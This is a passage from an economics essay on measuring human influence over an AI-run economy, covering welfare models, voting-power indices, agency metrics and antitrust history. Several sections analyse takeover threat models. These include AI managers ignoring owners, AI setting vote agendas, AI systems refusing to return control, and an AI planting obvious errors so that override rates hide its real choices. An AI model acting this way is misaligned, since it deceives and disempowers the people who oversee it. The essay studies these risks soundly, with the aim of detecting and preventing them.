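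In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, AI systems take over all important decisions and people can no longer interfere. Growth accelerates, and welfare is as high as a benevolent human planner could make it, since the systems maximise human utility and correct their own goals when circumstances change. Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment together with extinction as "doom", but their welfare formula includes only consumption and survival, so losing control does not in itself lower welfare. They call their probabilities rough guesses. If AI that can replace all human work, a takeover, misaligned goals and an inability to correct goals each have a 50 per cent chance, the probability of doom is about 19 per cent.

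The choice between the two later economies depends on the difference in their risks. People who keep control can also ruin themselves through war or bad policy, so the risk in Economy A is above zero. Tom Davidson expects good AI systems to make better decisions than people. If he is right, handing over control could reduce the risk, and the protection argument would then be a reason to choose Economy B.

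### Rights as goods

The first welfare theorem, on the efficiency of competitive markets, ignores any value that people place on influence itself. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, amends it by adding rights to the list of things people can have. In simplified notation, person i's welfare is

Wᵢ(xᵢ, aᵢ, I)

where xᵢ is what the person consumes, aᵢ is the person's set of autonomy rights, such as the right to redirect an investment, and I stands for institutions such as courts and auditors.

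Perrier then defines whose welfare counts. An AI system can be a tool, a delegate that chooses for someone else, an agent that runs its own affairs, or a welfare subject, meaning something whose experiences matter morally. People always count. AI agents and welfare subjects also count, but tools and delegates don't. An outcome is autonomy-Pareto efficient if it is Pareto efficient for everyone who counts, with rights included in their welfare.

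Under the amended theorem, a competitive equilibrium is efficient in this sense if seven conditions hold. The proof is the same as for the original theorem, except that each person's bundle contains rights as well as goods.

| Condition | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Society has settled which AI systems' welfare counts | A dispute over whether the firms' managers have interests of their own |
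| Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection | Nobody has specified who may redirect the 1,650 units |
| Delegates choose what their principals would choose, or prices fully correct for the difference | Managers who prefer computers to hospitals |
| Nobody can manipulate others' beliefs or wants without paying for it or facing regulation | An AI adviser that changes how shareholders want to vote |
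| People can verify the origin, quality and alignment of what they buy | Fake audits that sell for the same price as real ones |
| Everyone takes prices as given and chooses the best bundle they can afford | A few firms large enough to set the price of computing |
| People would always like slightly more of something that has a price | Owners who already have everything they want |

These conditions assume away most of what could go wrong. People would have little reason to worry about losing influence if nobody could manipulate anyone, every delegate served its principal, and outsiders could check all of this. The original theorem's conditions are unrealistic too, and Perrier presents the new ones partly as a way to find what needs repair by seeing which conditions fail. When a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, but the outcome could still be efficient by luck.

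A more serious limitation in comparing Economy A and Economy B is that the theorem covers only outcomes with the same institutions and the same assigned rights. If the managers of Economy B are the shareholders' delegates, the condition on delegates fails once the shareholders want hospitals. But suppose the law has assigned control of investment to the firms themselves. The theorem treats that assignment as fixed and does not assess whether people would be better off under a different law. Economy B could then count as efficient, because a move to Economy A would not be among the permitted changes.

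Perrier also gives an upper limit on the harm a delegate can do. Let D be the delegate's score for an outcome minus the outcome's value to the person, on the same scale. The person's loss is at most D for what the delegate chose minus D for what the person would have chosen. The agent that booked the 4 a.m. flight ignored the 100 units the traveller would have paid to avoid it, so D is 100 for that flight and 0 for the midday one. The traveller's loss of 50 is within the limit of 100. To apply this limit to an AI system that runs a firm, someone would have to know what the system is maximising.

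Economists might object that w ln s is enough because preferences already include autonomy. Perrier agrees for people whose preferences are stable, informed and unmanipulated. But he argues that people need autonomy to form such preferences, so a low w means little if the firms' own advisers produced it.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Perrier (2026) discusses the second welfare theorem. According to the classical version, markets can, under suitable conditions, reach any efficient outcome once the government has redistributed wealth. The theorem is an important part of the case for handling fairness through cash transfers. Applied to AI, it suggests that a generous universal income could make up for whatever people lose.

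Perrier's answer depends on what he calls non-fungible rights, for which no quantity of goods is an exact substitute. If the right to redirect the economy is one of these, no dividend can replace it, and prices and transfers alone can't produce an outcome that includes it, so the law has to assign the right or protect it directly. Under the formula ln c + w ln s, by contrast, enough extra consumption can make up for any partial loss of influence. With w at 0.1, a 19 per cent rise in consumption fully compensates for the fall in s to 0.175.

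The amended second theorem has seven conditions, several of which concern AI systems that count as having welfare. If a system's preferences vary with context, society needs a stable rule for which ones to use. It also needs rules for systems that rewrite, copy or merge themselves, so that they can be counted. Another condition is that nobody manipulates people's preferences after the government pays the transfers but before people spend the money. Perrier shows that the standard method of proving that transfers work requires all seven conditions, but allows that another method might not need them.

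Treating rights as goods comes closest to meeting Pettit's objection, because economists can then use the theorem to distinguish a right that the law protects from a benefit that depends on managers' goodwill. But this approach doesn't show which rights people would refuse to sell at any price, and economists have no market where they could observe this.

### Models in which power is an outcome

In all these extensions, the economist sets how much influence people have in the model and then calculates what it is worth. Political economists have built models in which the economy itself changes who has power.

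Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish de jure power, which comes from formal institutions such as voting rights, from de facto power, which comes from money, organisation or force. This distinction resembles that between nominal and effective control. When a country becomes democratic, ordinary people gain de jure power. But in the model, a landowning elite can respond by spending more on lobbying or paramilitary forces, and may offset the change entirely. In what Acemoglu and Robinson call a captured democracy, elections continue but economic institutions still favour the elite. Their examples come from the American South, Latin America and Liberia.

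Suppose the managers of Economy B get their way whenever their lobbying outweighs the shareholders' legal power. A reform that adds 10 units to the shareholders' power achieves nothing if the managers respond with another 10 units of lobbying, which would cost them less than 1 per cent of the 1,650. In a model like this, s depends on how much the firms can afford to spend defending their position. The comparison with landowners is imperfect, because landowners wanted cheap labour from people, while AI-run firms may only want people not to interfere.

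*The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) describes how people can lose influence without any lobbying. In the model, people learn about the world through their jobs and use that knowledge when they vote. A customs specialist at a port understands inspections, while a coordinator understands how inspections, ships and trains fit together, and so can better judge a plan to expand the port. Politicians put more effort into good policies when voters can recognise them, but employers don't pay workers extra for being better voters.

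AI's effect on democracy then depends on which jobs it takes. Suppose a hundred workers include 20 coordinators, who can judge 80 per cent of complex policies, and 80 specialists, who can judge 40 per cent. The average worker can judge 48 per cent. Suppose AI then takes over the work of ten people, and everyone who loses a job finds another in the remaining positions.

| What AI takes over | Coordinators | Specialists | Average understanding |
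|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 | 48% |
| Half of the coordination | 11 | 89 | 44% |
| An eighth of the specialist work | 22 | 78 | 49% |

Output rises by the same 11 per cent in both cases, but firms will automate coordination if that saves even slightly more labour. Bonomi proves that they can make this choice even when automating the narrow work would leave people better off overall. His welfare criterion adds voters' understanding to output, which the standard growth model doesn't do, but only because better-informed voters get better government.

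The evidence for this mechanism is still thin. Bonomi finds that Dutch workers answer questions about family policy more accurately when their job knowledge matches the questions, but says this doesn't establish cause and effect. The model also assumes that everyone has a job. If people stopped working altogether, as they could in Restrepo's economy without much loss of output, they would lose this source of political knowledge whichever jobs AI took first.

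The economist Roger Myerson raises a similar worry without equations in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He divides workers into "networkers", who process information and could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Electricity and fast communication made networkers more valuable in the 20th century, and he suggests that the growth of this educated middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI can replace networkers, so larger organisations could need fewer people to direct them, though Myerson calls all such predictions informed speculation. He suggests that a tax on AI could pay for human education, and he wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions.

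His argument shows a weakness of the representative household. If ten people directed the whole economy and the other ninety had no influence, s would still be 1, because people would be directing all the spending. A growth model that tracked only humanity's combined share would not show that the ninety had lost their influence. To include this loss, the model would need a separate s for each group and some way for one group's wealth to reduce another's influence.

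### The numbers nobody knows

| Objection to the standard model | Extension that addresses it | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| People want influence as well as consumption | Influence in utility | The value of w, and whether people care about their share or the amount they direct |
| People may need influence to protect their living standards | A yearly risk that their claims fail | The risk in each economy, and how far consumption would fall |
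| Money can't replace some rights | Rights as goods | Which rights these are, and what the others are worth |
| The economy itself changes who has power | Political-economy models | How quickly wealth or lost knowledge turns into lost influence |
| AI systems' welfare may count too | A weight on AI consumption | Whether they have welfare, and how much weight it deserves |

Economists usually choose a model's unknown numbers so that its results match past data. That won't work for w, because a model with w at 0 and a model with w at 0.92 can predict the same output, investment and consumption, and differ only in the value they assign to the result. Past data help only slightly more with the risk that people's claims will fail. Even with a 1.4 per cent risk of failure each year, Economy B could run for decades without one, and until a failure happened its accounts would be the same as those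 of an economy with no risk.

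## Measuring influence directly

Growth models that include influence need a figure for how much spending people can direct, and so far economists have had to assume one. To measure it, an investigator must first decide whose influence counts. The hundred people in Economy A can redirect 1,650 units together, but one of them acting alone can redirect almost nothing, so a figure for the group would differ greatly from an average of what each person could redirect alone.

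The investigator must also choose which decisions to include. People in Economy B have full control over what milk they buy and none over the data centres, so a simple average would depend on how many small purchases were included. Weighting each decision by the money involved is better, and gives an average of 17.5 per cent in Economy B. But it gives too little weight to important decisions that cost almost nothing, such as a change in who may own shares.

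Influence is defined by what would change if people chose differently. Shares of income, votes or spending are the easiest data to find, and formal rights are written down in laws and company documents, but neither measures this directly. Investigators will be tempted to use shares instead, which can be badly misleading even in a simple vote.

### Votes and voting power

Suppose a company has four owners, and a resolution needs 51 of the 100 votes to pass. An AI-run investment fund has 50 votes, and three people, Ann, Ben and Cai, have 20, 20 and 10. People hold half the votes, so they appear to have half the influence.

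The Banzhaf index measures how often an owner's votes make a difference. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who argued in 1965 that some towns on a New York county board had votes that could never change a result. To calculate it, analysts list every group of owners that could pass a resolution and count, for each owner, the groups that would fail without that owner's votes. An owner's score is that count divided by the sum of all owners' counts.

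| Group that can pass a resolution | Votes | Members it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fund, Ann | 70 | Fund, Ann |
| Fund, Ben | 70 | Fund, Ben |
| Fund, Cai | 60 | Fund, Cai |
| Fund, Ann, Ben | 90 | Fund |
| Fund, Ann, Cai | 80 | Fund |
| Fund, Ben, Cai | 80 | Fund |
| All four | 100 | Fund |

Seven groups need the fund, and each person is needed in one group, which makes ten cases in total. The fund therefore has 70 per cent of the voting power and each person has 10 per cent. Cai has half as many votes as Ann but the same voting power.

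If the fund buys one vote from Ben, it has 51 of the 100 votes and can pass anything alone. People's share of the votes falls from 50 to 49 per cent, but their voting power falls from 30 per cent to zero.

The result also depends on the voting rule and on whether people vote together. If a resolution needed 67 votes, a fund with 51 would have to win over Ann or Ben, who would have 40 per cent of the power between them. If the fund had 50 votes and a resolution needed 51, three people who always voted as a bloc would together have half the power instead of 30 per cent, because neither side could pass anything without the other.

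However, the index measures only nominal control, which is the power the rules allow. A fund that always voted as its human clients asked would still score 70 per cent. The hundred people own all the shares in both Economy A and Economy B, so an index calculated from the share register would give them all the power in both, even though the managers in Economy B ignore the results of their votes.

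### Indicators for a whole economy

Kulveit and his co-authors propose a longer list of things to track. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the scale of unsupervised spending by AI, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that people create and the depth of people's relationships with AI. For politics, their measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and how large a part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces.

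They also want to know how a change in one area affects the others, for example whether AI systems take part in lobbying. They admit there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a system serves people, and leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

Some of the indicators are hard to define. Suppose a designer produces 10 units a year alone and 30 with an AI system that costs the value of 5 units. AI's share of output is 17 per cent if we count what the firm pays for the system, and 67 per cent if we count what the firm would lose without it. If the system produces nothing without the designer, the designer's share by the second method is 100 per cent, and the two shares add up to 167 per cent.

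Labour's share of income is easier to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, workers in the United States received 52.8 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent, while hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent after inflation. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960.

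A different series, which compares pay and benefits with all domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of that income.

AI does not account for all of this. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The economist Gregory Daco also thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI, according to Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). In early 2025, Kulveit and his co-authors described labour's share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. They used different data, so comparing their figure with the 52.8 per cent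 would exaggerate the recent fall.

The labour share is still worth tracking because it roughly measures how much firms depend on people, but it is a poor measure of whether people could redirect the economy if they tried.

Household consumption has changed much less. Using 2024 data, Kulveit and his co-authors put US consumer spending at around 70 per cent of GDP, which happens to be the share in the earlier economy of the running example.

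Spending and corporate decisions by AI systems are much harder to track. National accounts record whether a household, a firm or a government bought something, but not whether a person or an AI system chose it. Anthropic could count the roughly $4,000 that its agents traded in Project Deal because it ran the whole market. To get a national figure, statisticians would have to ask firms which purchases no person had approved, and define approval so that clicking "yes" without reading doesn't count.

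### Who can decide without whom

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the loss of human decision-making. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

It is built on decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a choice whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it would lose that ability without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The company with four owners shows why the minimal ones matter:

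| | Fund has 50 votes | Fund has 51 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive coalitions | 7 | 8 |
| Decisive coalitions that include a person | 7 | 7 |
| Minimal decisive coalitions | The fund with any one person | The fund alone |
| Size of the minimal coalitions | 2 | 1 |
| People's share of their members | Half | None |

Seven of the eight decisive coalitions include people, but all seven would still win without them because the fund's 51 votes are a majority. Counting the coalitions that include people would therefore overstate people's influence.

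The model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This happens if a fund has 51 votes and the owners settle everything by simple majority. The definition also covers a hundred people who settle everything unanimously, since the only decisive coalition is all of them. An investigator therefore has to check both whether only one coalition is left and who is in it.

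Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce people's influence over decisions. On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members together are decisive.

Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in decisions. If automation removes two of a board's five directors, two people can form a majority where it used to take three.

AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power. Suppose four AI systems join the five human directors, and a decision now takes five votes out of nine. People still hold a majority of the seats, and no coalition can win without at least one person. But only one of the 126 five-vote coalitions that could pass a decision consists entirely of people, so people can pass a decision on their own only if all five agree.

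AI agenda control leaves the votes alone and changes what people vote on. An AI system might drop the hospitals from the list of investment plans before the shareholders see it. Even an honest list may not be enough to protect them, because the order of votes can decide the result. Suppose the hundred shareholders rank three plans like this:

| Shareholders | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
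|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Computers | Hospitals | Parks |
| 33 | Hospitals | Parks | Computers |
| 33 | Parks | Computers | Hospitals |

Computers beat hospitals by 67 votes to 33, hospitals beat parks by 67 to 33, and parks beat computers by 66 to 34. If the meeting first compares hospitals with parks, hospitals win and then lose to computers. If it first compares computers with hospitals, computers win and then lose to parks. An AI system that set the order of the votes could decide whether computers or parks won, even though every shareholder voted freely and every vote counted.

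In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching trends such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system's authority covers. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because people who never override an AI system may have stopped checking it or may be getting excellent advice. Boudreaux also says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, since he can now write apps and build simulations.

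Moon and Boudreaux are working on "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human control if they had to. Boudreaux argues that organisations might fail to do so because AI systems already in control might not give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from every institution that relied on it could be very expensive.

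### Power as the number of goals people can reach

Jobst Heitzig, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham measure power by how many different goals a person could achieve. In Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a goal is simply a set of outcomes that someone might want. For each goal, they estimate the probability V that the person would achieve it if they had it, allowing for human mistakes, limited information and other people's behaviour. The person's power is

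W = log₂ (V₁² + V₂² + … + Vₙ²)

over all n possible goals. The unit is the bit, which is one free choice between two certain results. Someone who can choose between k certain results has log₂ k bits, so four results are worth 2 bits and eight are worth 3. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. Two certain results are worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with two results of its own, is worth 0.

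This approach works for the case of the contented owners because it doesn't require knowing what they want. If the owners can't get a hospital, they have less power, even if none of them has ever wanted one.

The results look odd for an individual voter, though. Suppose the only question is whether 300 units go to hospitals or computers, and the other 99 shareholders in Economy A are equally likely to vote either way. Hospitals need 51 votes.

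| Who wants the result | Chance of hospitals if they want them | Chance of computers if they want them | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shareholder in Economy A | 50% | 58% | −0.77 bits |
| One shareholder in Economy B | 0% | 100% | 0 bits |
| All hundred in Economy A, acting together | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| All hundred in Economy B, acting together | 0% | 100% | 0 bits |

An individual shareholder scores higher in Economy B because the computers' behavior is certain, and the metric gives full credit for a goal that would have come about anyway. In Economy A, voters face a nearly even chance of either result. Adding up individual scores would therefore put Economy B ahead, whereas scoring the hundred shareholders as a group puts Economy A ahead, as we would expect.

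Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention a collective measure like this as an alternative, but they build their main measure from individuals' power. They also derive the formula from explicit axioms. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power. Power over two unrelated matters must also add up, which is why the formula uses a logarithm.

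The metric partly fixes a problem with simply counting options. If the owners in Economy A can put any whole number of units from 0 to 1,650 into hospitals, they have about 10.7 bits. Counting in half units doubles the number of options but adds only 1 bit.

Allowing for mistakes also stops a very long menu from counting as a lot of freedom. Suppose a shopper picks the oat milk they want about 20 times as often as any other single brand. With 19 brands on the shelf, they get the right one about half the time and score 2.4 bits, but with 4,000 they almost never get it and score −3.3 bits. However, a choice between brands still scores the same as a choice between hospitals and data centres if the probabilities are the same.

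To combine people's power, the 2026 paper uses

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where I is each person's power and a higher ξ gives more protection to people who have little. With ξ at 1, two people with 4 bits each give a total of 3. If one has 8 bits and the other has none, the total is slightly below 0. This would reveal a loss that the growth models miss, when a few people direct everything and the rest direct nothing. However, someone has to choose ξ. To guarantee that no gain for the other 99 people could justify taking one person's last bit, it would have to be at least about 6.65.

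Heitzig and Potham designed the metric as a goal for AI systems, and applying it to a real economy would be very difficult. An investigator would need a model of how the whole economy responds to each goal people might have. Their 2026 paper contains no measurements, and they warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking. They also suggest that an AI system maximising this kind of power might sometimes give people false beliefs about each other, if those beliefs helped them achieve more goals.

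### Asking experts

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of how much power academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments each have over the development and use of AI. The index would describe each group's power over each of the others by its bases (such as money or data), its means (such as passing laws), its scope (what it can get the other group to do) and its degree (how much it changes the probability that the other group does it). It would also include what one group gives up to exert influence and what the other loses by refusing.

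Degree, the change in the probability of an outcome, is the measure closest to the definition of influence. If a shareholder vote raises the chance of new hospitals from 5 to 95 per cent, its degree is 90 percentage points. The cost to the side exerting influence also helps in assessing in-between cases, such as a company board that can overrule its AI systems only by letting the share price collapse.

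Kim and colleagues have designed the framework but have not yet calculated an index. They suggest questioning a panel of experts anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the experts would see a summary of the answers and could revise their own. None of the four groups consists of AI systems, so the index would show technology companies gaining power over governments but could miss managers in Economy B who were no longer accountable to anyone.

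Expert ratings have worked on a large scale before. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts how far political power in each country depends on wealth, gender and social group. The wealth scale runs from a virtual monopoly for the rich to roughly equal power for everyone. V-Dem combines these ratings into an index of equal access to power, using a statistical model to adjust for differences in experts' standards.

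Experts can take into account that a law exists only on paper, which a share register can't show. But V-Dem compares people with other people, so the hundred shareholders in Economy B, who are equally rich and equally powerless over the 1,650, could get a perfect score for equality. V-Dem's method would suit a new question, such as how often large firms act on their owners' decisions when their managers disagree. The experts would still need evidence, and they might have none in an economy where the owners were content.

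### What would differ between Economy A and Economy B

Suppose the owners are content in both economies, and AI systems make every investment decision for them.

| Measure | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Same | Same |
| Consumption as a share of output | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| AI's share of output | Same | Same |
| Major investment decisions that AI systems make | All | All |
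| AI recommendations that people override | None | None |
| People's voting power, from the share register | 100% | 100% |
| Smallest coalition that can redirect the 1,650 in practice | 51 people | The managers alone |
| People's collective power over the hospital decision | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Effect of a vote on the chance of hospitals | Large | None |

The amount of unsupervised AI spending depends on what "unsupervised" means. If it means that nobody checks the spending, the amount could be 1,650 units in both economies. If it means that nobody could stop the spending, the amount is zero in Economy A and 1,650 units in Economy B.

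Only the last three measures in the table distinguish the two economies. The others are easier to collect and can help investigators decide what to examine. For example, if consumption fell sharply as a share of output, an investigator would have good reason to check whether shareholders could reverse the fall.

### How the measures can go wrong

Many of the proposed indicators count delegation as a loss. For example, the fraction of corporate decisions that AI systems make would rise to 100 per cent in Economy A, even though the owners could take every decision back. A rule designed to keep that fraction low could force people to make worse decisions without giving them more control. A better indicator would be how much delegated spending people could redirect within, say, a year. A convincing test would also have to check whether anyone still had the skills to redirect it.

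Measures of everyday decisions can also miss influence over the rules. When the company with four owners requires 67 votes, Ann and Ben together have 40 per cent of the voting power, even though the fund has 51 votes. But if 51 votes are enough to change the 67-vote rule, the fund can take that power away at any time. An investigator therefore needs to measure separately who can amend the rules, dismiss the managers and decide what goes on the agenda. The owners in Economy A may take no part in daily decisions and still control all three.

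A measure that rewards human involvement can lead to involvement that exists only on paper. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in important areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. But if a law required a person to sign every investment above 10 units, a firm could hire someone to approve a thousand plans a day and replace them if they refused one. The AI system and the signatory would each have a formal veto, so the Banzhaf index would give each half the power, even though the signatory would have almost none in practice.

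Inspectors could test whether signatories really review an AI system's plans by slipping in some that any careful reviewer should reject. Airport security services already test their staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. A signatory who approves 19 bad plans out of 20 has little control. Override rates are easier to fake, because an AI system could include a few obvious errors for people to correct while keeping the decisions that matter most to its goals. Asking signatories whether they feel in control is also unreliable, since people can be satisfied without noticing what they have lost.

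### What would count against a claimed loss

A sceptic could object that "influence" is too vague for a claim about its loss to be proved wrong. Someone making the claim could take unhappiness with the economy as a sign that people have lost influence over it, and happiness as a sign that they haven't noticed the loss. This criticism is fair for some versions of the claim, such as "Humanity is losing its grip on the economy", which doesn't predict anything an investigator could check.

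Evidence can refute a claim about particular people and a particular decision. Someone who claims that the hundred shareholders can't redirect the 1,650 units should say what would refute the claim before looking at the evidence. For example, the claim fails if a majority votes to move 300 units to hospitals and the firms build the hospitals within three years, even though the managers would have preferred to buy computers. The managers' preference matters because if they had also wanted hospitals, the firms might have built them without a vote.

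One success could still be luck or a special concession, so repeated tests would be better. Suppose the shareholders pick ten kinds of spending and toss a coin for each to decide whether to ask for more or less of it. If the firms ignored them, spending would move in the requested direction about half the time, and the chance of nine or more matches out of ten would be about 1 per cent. Such a result would be strong evidence against the claimed loss of influence.

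Shareholders won't decide large investments by coin toss, but close votes can serve a similar purpose. Companies where a resolution passes with 51 per cent are probably much like those where it fails with 49 per cent, so a difference in what they do next is probably due to the vote. Suppose firms carry out 18 of 20 resolutions that narrowly pass, and make the proposed change anyway in 3 of 20 cases where the resolution narrowly fails. Passing the resolution then raises the chance of the change from 15 to 90 per cent, an effect of 75 percentage points. If that effect stayed large for major decisions while AI systems took over more of the work, the prediction that people would lose influence would be wrong for those firms. If it shrank towards zero, that would be evidence against the optimists' view.

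Different claims about influence need different tests. To test whether an AI adviser controls shareholders' votes, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the shareholders a different adviser and compare how the two halves vote. If they voted alike, that would be evidence against either adviser steering them, unless both advisers had the same bias. A claim that people have permanently lost influence is much harder to confirm, but a single case of people regaining it would refute the claim.

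None of these tests can distinguish Economy A from the goodwill economy, because managers in both do what the shareholders ask. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to find out what happens when the managers strongly object, and whether a court could make them comply.

If the owners never ask for anything, there are no votes to study. An investigator should then report that the owners' influence is untested, and not treat the lack of requests as evidence that they have influence or that they lack it. The owners could test it by asking for something they don't especially need but that is large enough for the managers to mind.

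## How antitrust law chose between consumer welfare and economic power

Antitrust law limits monopolies, cartels and mergers. American judges once used it partly to stop a few firms from holding too much power. Since the late 1970s they have mostly asked whether a firm's conduct hurts consumers, usually by looking at prices and output. The change shows that institutions may favor measuring welfare over limiting power when they have to choose.

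### The older aim of dispersing power

Congress passed the first federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act, in 1890. Senator John Sherman argued that people who would not accept a king in politics should not accept one over the production and sale of necessities. Lina Khan (2017), in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, points out that prices were stable or slowly falling at the time, which suggests that Congress wanted more than low prices.

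The economist Mark Glick traces the same concern through later decades in *An Economic Defense of Multiple Antitrust Goals* (2022). He quotes a 1948 dissent by Justice William O. Douglas, who wanted industrial power scattered into many hands so that people's fortunes would not depend on the whims of "a few self-appointed men". Enforcement was much weaker than the speeches. The administration that signed the Sherman Act brought seven cases in its remaining 32 months, and for decades the only person jailed under the act was a union leader, Eugene Debs.

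In 1962 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a merger between Brown, a shoe manufacturer, and Kinney, a chain of shoe shops. Together they sold more than a fifth of women's shoes in 32 cities, but the merged company would have controlled only about 7 per cent of the country's shoe shops. The justices acknowledged that large chains could sell more cheaply than independent shops and that this benefited consumers. They still ruled against the merger because they believed Congress had accepted "occasional higher costs and prices" for the sake of decentralisation. They didn't say how much prices could rise before decentralisation stopped being worth it.

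### Bork's single test

Robert Bork, a law professor at Yale, thought judges should not make that trade-off. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), he argued that consumer welfare was the only legitimate goal of antitrust law. He claimed that Congress had intended this, and that choosing between cheap goods and small shops was a political decision that elected politicians should make. According to Brietzke's *Robert Bork, The Antitrust Paradox* (1979), Bork also saw consumer welfare as a common measure that judges could use to compare the harm from a firm's market power with the benefit from its lower costs.

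Bork's definition of consumer welfare was unusual because it included producers' profits. Hovenkamp (2019), in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?*, gives the example of a merger that raises prices by $1,000 but saves the firms $1,200 in costs. Bork would have allowed it, since the firms gain more than their customers lose. Under the consumer welfare standard as most lawyers now understand it, the merger is illegal because customers are worse off.

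The Supreme Court had already begun to move toward Bork's view, partly because of his earlier articles. In 1977 it stopped automatically banning manufacturers from limiting where dealers could sell their products. In 1979 it called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription", a phrase from Bork's book. In *The Antitrust Consumer Welfare Paradox*, Orbach (2010) complains that the courts borrowed the term without working out what it meant.

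In practice, judges and officials looked at prices and output. The government's 1968 merger guidelines aimed to preserve market structures that encourage competition. The 1982 guidelines aimed to stop firms from gaining market power, defined as the ability to profitably keep prices above competitive levels.

### The case for one standard

The older approach sometimes protected firms from competition. In 1958, Utah Pie had about two-thirds of Salt Lake City's frozen pie market. National rivals cut their prices, and by 1961 its share had fallen to 45 per cent. Utah Pie sued, and in 1967 the Supreme Court sided with it, although the market had become more competitive and pies cheaper.

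Congress made the same mistake. In the 1930s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, found that chain grocers undercut independent grocers by about 7 per cent on average. Congress responded by restricting the discounts that large buyers could get from suppliers. A chain could still get a discount that reflected real savings if it proved them. Small firms, too, can evidently use political power against consumers.

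Wright and Ginsburg (2013), in *The Goals of Antitrust*, argue that a welfare standard made decisions more predictable. A judge no longer had to ask whether a merger would reduce the number of small businesses, and a cartel could no longer defend itself by claiming to save consumers from the effects of competition. Hovenkamp adds that critics who prefer smaller firms and higher prices have yet to show that most people would be better off that way. Shoppers often choose the large, cheap seller, but their choices don't show how many sellers they would like there to be, because no single purchase decides that number.

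### The case against it

Khan wrote *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* as a law student and became chair of the FTC in 2021. She argues that a firm can gain control over a market while keeping prices low, so looking for price increases can miss its growing power. Investors kept supporting Amazon through years of losses because it was growing. By some estimates, it handled 46 per cent of American online shopping when she wrote the paper, and many of its competitors relied on its website and warehouses to reach their own customers.

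Khan objects partly because officials who wait for prices to rise act only after a firm has become powerful enough to raise them, when competition is much harder to restore. Someone who cares only about consumers could accept this argument. But Khan also thinks it is a mistake to judge competition by its results at all. She wants courts to ask whether power is spread widely enough to keep markets competitive, because she thinks Congress wanted to protect people as workers, business owners and citizens, not just as consumers.

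In *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* (2023), the economists Atkinson and Ward reply that Khan misapplied the economics of platforms, which serve buyers and sellers at once. They believe regulators can distinguish harmful from helpful conduct with existing methods.

Glick's main objection concerns democracy. Large firms can use their wealth to influence governments, for example to win subsidies or avoid competition. He argues that the consumer welfare standard could be widened to include workers' wages, but that no version of it could cover political democracy. The standard values things by what people are willing to pay, and democracy is not something people buy.

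Glick still treats welfare as the goal, but he wants a broader "general welfare standard", under which democracy counts because it makes people's lives better, partly by giving them more control. In *Why Economists Should Support Populist Antitrust Goals*, Glick, Lozada and Bush (2022) argue that reformers who make the competitive process itself the goal confuse a means with an end. So the critics disagree with one another about whether dispersed power is valuable in itself, much as Pettit and welfarists disagree about Economy B.

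### One platform under both tests

Suppose the town in the oat milk example buys 120 litres a day at 2 units a litre, with demand of Q = 160 − 20P. Producers receive 1.2 units of the price, and local shops need the other 0.8 to cover their costs. A platform then starts delivering oat milk. It pays producers the same 1.2, spends 0.5 on delivery and charges 1.5, so it loses 0.2 on every litre.

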